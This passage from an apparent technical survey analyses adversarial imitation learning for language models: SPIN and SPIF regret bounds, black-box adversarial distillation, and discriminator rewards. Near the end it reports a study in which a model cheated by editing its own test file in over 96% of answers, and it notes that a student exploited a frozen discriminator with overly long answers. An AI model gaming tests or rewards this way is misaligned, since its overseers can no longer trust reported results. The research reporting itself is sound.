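$$\max_w\min_\pi\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^E}w(x,y)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}w(x,y)\Big]-\psi(w).$$

This is the original game with $H=1$ and a penalty $\psi$ on the reward. If $\psi$ only limits rewards to between $-R$ and $R$, the policy player minimises $R$ times the L1 distance from the expert. Li and colleagues show that a linear version of SPIN plays this game, but with unbounded log-ratio rewards. They link the usual logistic version to the KL divergence. When $\beta\ge1$, each round multiplies this divergence by at most $1-1/\beta$.

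Their general algorithm alternates two regularised updates:

$$w^{(t)}=\arg\max_w\Big\{\langle w,\pi^E-\pi^{(t)}\rangle-\psi(w)-\zeta D_f(w,w^{(t-1)})\Big\},\qquad \pi^{(t+1)}\propto\pi^{(t)}e^{w^{(t)}/\beta}.$$

The Bregman divergence $D_f$ keeps the reward close to its previous value. If $D_f$ is half the squared Euclidean distance and $\psi$ only restricts $w$ to a convex set, the reward update is a projected gradient step of size $1/\zeta$, as in online gradient descent.

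The proof adds the two players' regrets, as in online apprenticeship learning. Let $BR^2$ be the largest divergence $D_f$ between the best reward and any other in the class. With $\zeta=\sqrt T/(BR^2)$, Li and colleagues bound the adversary's regret by order $BR^2\sqrt T$. The policy player's update is multiplicative weights again, so against any fixed policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle w^{(t)},\pi-\pi^{(t)}\rangle\ \le\ \frac{TR^2}{2\beta}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{(1)}).$$

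They bound the divergence by a constant $D$ and set $\beta=\sqrt T/D$. Dividing the sum of the regrets by $T$ gives their theorem:

$$\text{duality gap}\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{(D+B)R^2}{\sqrt T}\right).$$

The theorem replaces the penalty $\psi$ with a hard limit on rewards. It therefore does not use the penalty's curvature, and the rate is $1/\sqrt T$.

Li and colleagues conclude that smaller rewards give a better guarantee. A finite limit on the rewards does matter, but much of the apparent gain from lowering it comes from rescaling, since halving every reward also halves the duality gap of the same pair of players. With the best $\beta$, the policy player's part of the bound is $R\sqrt{2D/T}$, which is the same fraction of the largest possible gap, $2R$, for every $R$. With the theorem's own $\beta$, the term $\beta D$ equals $\sqrt T$ and doesn't shrink with $R$.

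### What a single decision makes easier

A response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the learner has no dynamics to estimate and no states to explore. It needs only computation to sample its own responses. The occupancy measure is the probability of the prompt times $\pi(y\mid x)$, so the payoff is linear in the response probabilities and doesn't contain the product of probabilities that made the two-step game non-convex.

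With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), though, there are about $10^{1325}$ possible responses of 256 tokens. The bound depends on this number only through $D$, and a good starting model makes $D$ much smaller. Suppose the expert's log-probability for its own answers is higher than the starting model's by an average of 0.1 per token. For 256 tokens, the divergence from the starting model to the expert is then about 26. Reducing the policy player's part of the bound to a tenth of the largest possible gap would take about 1,300 rounds. After three rounds, a typical number in practice, this part is still about twice the largest possible gap.

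The theorem also uses the expert's true distribution, while the data usually contain one reference answer per prompt. An adversary with a separate reward for every response could give $R$ to the recorded answer and $-R$ to every other response, which would teach the model nothing about other good answers. Success therefore depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Treating a response as one action doesn't solve the problem of what to average either. The guarantee applies to a mixture that picks one of the saved models for each whole response. Averaging the models' next-token probabilities gives a different policy, for the same reason that equal averaging failed in the two-step example.

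### The algorithm and its results

Li and colleagues derive a new method, self-play imitation fine-tuning (SPIF), from the LS-IQ penalty $\psi(w)=\tfrac c2(\mathbb E_{\pi^E}[w^2]+\mathbb E_\pi[w^2])$. As in LS-IQ, this keeps the adversary's best reward within fixed limits, here $-1/c$ and $1/c$, and makes fitting the implicit reward a least-squares problem. With $\ell=\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi^{(t)}(y\mid x)\big)$, each round minimises

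$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{reference}}\big[(\beta\ell-\tfrac1c)^2\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{own answers}}\big[(\beta\ell+\tfrac1c)^2\big]+\tfrac\zeta2\,\mathbb E_{\text{both}}\big[\ell^2\big].$$

The experiments use $\beta=\zeta=0.001$ and $c=2$. Without the last term, the target for a reference answer would be $\ell=500$, which would make the answer $e^{500}$ times as likely. This is impossible for most answers because a probability can't exceed 1. If we take the loss as printed and consider one reference answer on its own, the last term moves the best value to about $\ell=1$, which makes the answer 2.7 times as likely. In theory, this term limits the change far more than the bound on rewards does. Removing it lowered the score on one benchmark by 1.9 points and on the other three by at most 0.4, so the low learning rate probably limited the changes as well.

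The experiments used 50,000 UltraChat examples, three models and five random seeds, and the self-play methods ran for three rounds. In the table below, the first three columns show the average of the published scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense (ARC-Challenge, MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). The last two show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

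| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 | 84.9 | 33.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 | 85.7 | 36.9 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 | 86.3 | 39.1 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 | 87.2 | 39.5 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 | 88.6 | 40.4 |

SPIF has the highest average for every model, but its lead over SPACE is at most 1.3 points, and the tables don't show how much scores varied between seeds. SPIF's gradients were also steadier than SPIN's. Its gradient norm mostly stayed between 10 and 100 during training, while SPIN's fell from around 10,000 to 0.0001. Rewards could also be too small, since $c=8$ did worse than $c=2$. The lower setting of $c=0.5$ also did worse than $c=2$.

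The runs meet few of the theorem's conditions:

| The theorem assumes | In the SPIF runs |
|---|---|
| One decision and a linear payoff | Yes |
| The model class contains the expert and the reward class contains the true reward | Unknown |
| A hard limit on rewards | No, although the rewards stayed small |
| Exact expert distribution | No, only a sample of its answers |
| Exact updates for both players | No, three epochs of gradient steps on one non-convex network |
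| $\beta=\sqrt T/D$ | No, 0.001 instead of about 0.07 for $T=3$ and $D=26$ |
| The average of all policies | No, the last model |

The theorem therefore motivates the loss but doesn't explain the scores. In a six-round run, SPIF's gains levelled off after the third round. Li and colleagues see this as the limit that the demonstrations set for any imitator, but without the expert's scores on these benchmarks, it is hard to tell such a limit from ordinary diminishing returns. The OpenAI models that generated UltraChat may also give worse answers than Qwen3 to some prompts, and in those cases the game trains the model to prefer the worse answer.

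### Distillation against a separate discriminator

Other methods return to GAIL's arrangement, with a second network as the adversary. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use it for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". Their teacher, GPT-5-Chat, reveals only its text and not its token probabilities. They collected its answers to 200,000 prompts and trained students in two stages:

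1. For one epoch, the student learns the teacher's answers by supervised fine-tuning, while the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's.
2. For two more epochs, the student writes eight answers per prompt and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The discriminator keeps training on the student's new answers.

The discriminator uses the same logistic loss on score differences as SPIN, but its score is free-standing rather than a log-ratio. GPT-4o graded the students' answers to 500 held-out prompts against its own, with a score of 50 meaning equal quality. The teacher scored 51.7.

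| Student | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Human judges also preferred the adversarially trained students in most comparisons. But these scores don't measure how well the students imitate the teacher. The 14B student outscored the teacher with answers averaging 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 after plain fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths, which may inflate the results.

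Their ablations show why the adversary has to keep training. When they trained a discriminator first and then froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7B student scored 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning. A larger discriminator didn't help, although in theory a stronger adversary would only tighten the guarantee.

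Ye and colleagues train the discriminator only on the student's latest answers, as does *GLARE* (2026), which trains a model to continue recorded meetings. The regret argument suggests that the discriminator should also train on answers from earlier rounds. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* by drawing half of each discriminator batch from a pool of recent comparisons. They prove that an answer's ideal score is the log of the ratio between its probability under the teacher and its probability among the negatives, so including older answers as negatives changes the reward. In their example, the teacher gives one of two answers 80% of the time and the current student gives it 20% of the time, so the ideal scores of the two answers differ by 2.77. If half the negatives come from earlier students that gave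 each answer equally often, the difference falls to 2.01.

With three seeds per student, the pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. It held only about 16 steps' worth of answers, a much shorter memory than the one in the regret bound. The same experiments are also a separate check on the original method. Under three different judges, its advantage over plain fine-tuning was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.1, 2.4 and 1.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

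### Style is easier to imitate than correctness

A discriminator can reward a model only for reducing the differences it detects between the model's outputs and human ones. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model on human fixes for faulty programs. With the discriminator's score as the only reward, the model learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but it didn't fix more programs. Reinforcement learning on test results alone fixed more programs but tended to rewrite them from scratch. Multiplying the two rewards raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

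The discriminator also helped when the tests were unreliable. In an arithmetic task where the model could cheat by editing its own test file, reinforcement learning on the test result led to cheating in more than 96% of answers, even with a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model. Adding the discriminator reduced this to 1%, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained the same cheat. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating becomes common, the discriminator can use it to identify the model's answers. But the discriminator can also rely on irrelevant cues. When it was given full stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on their length, and the model's stories varied widely in length during training.

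For tasks without an automatic test, *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains the adversary to reason before it judges which answer came from the expert. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* scores the reasoning as well as the final answer, and reuses the learned reward after training to rank candidate answers and locate errors.
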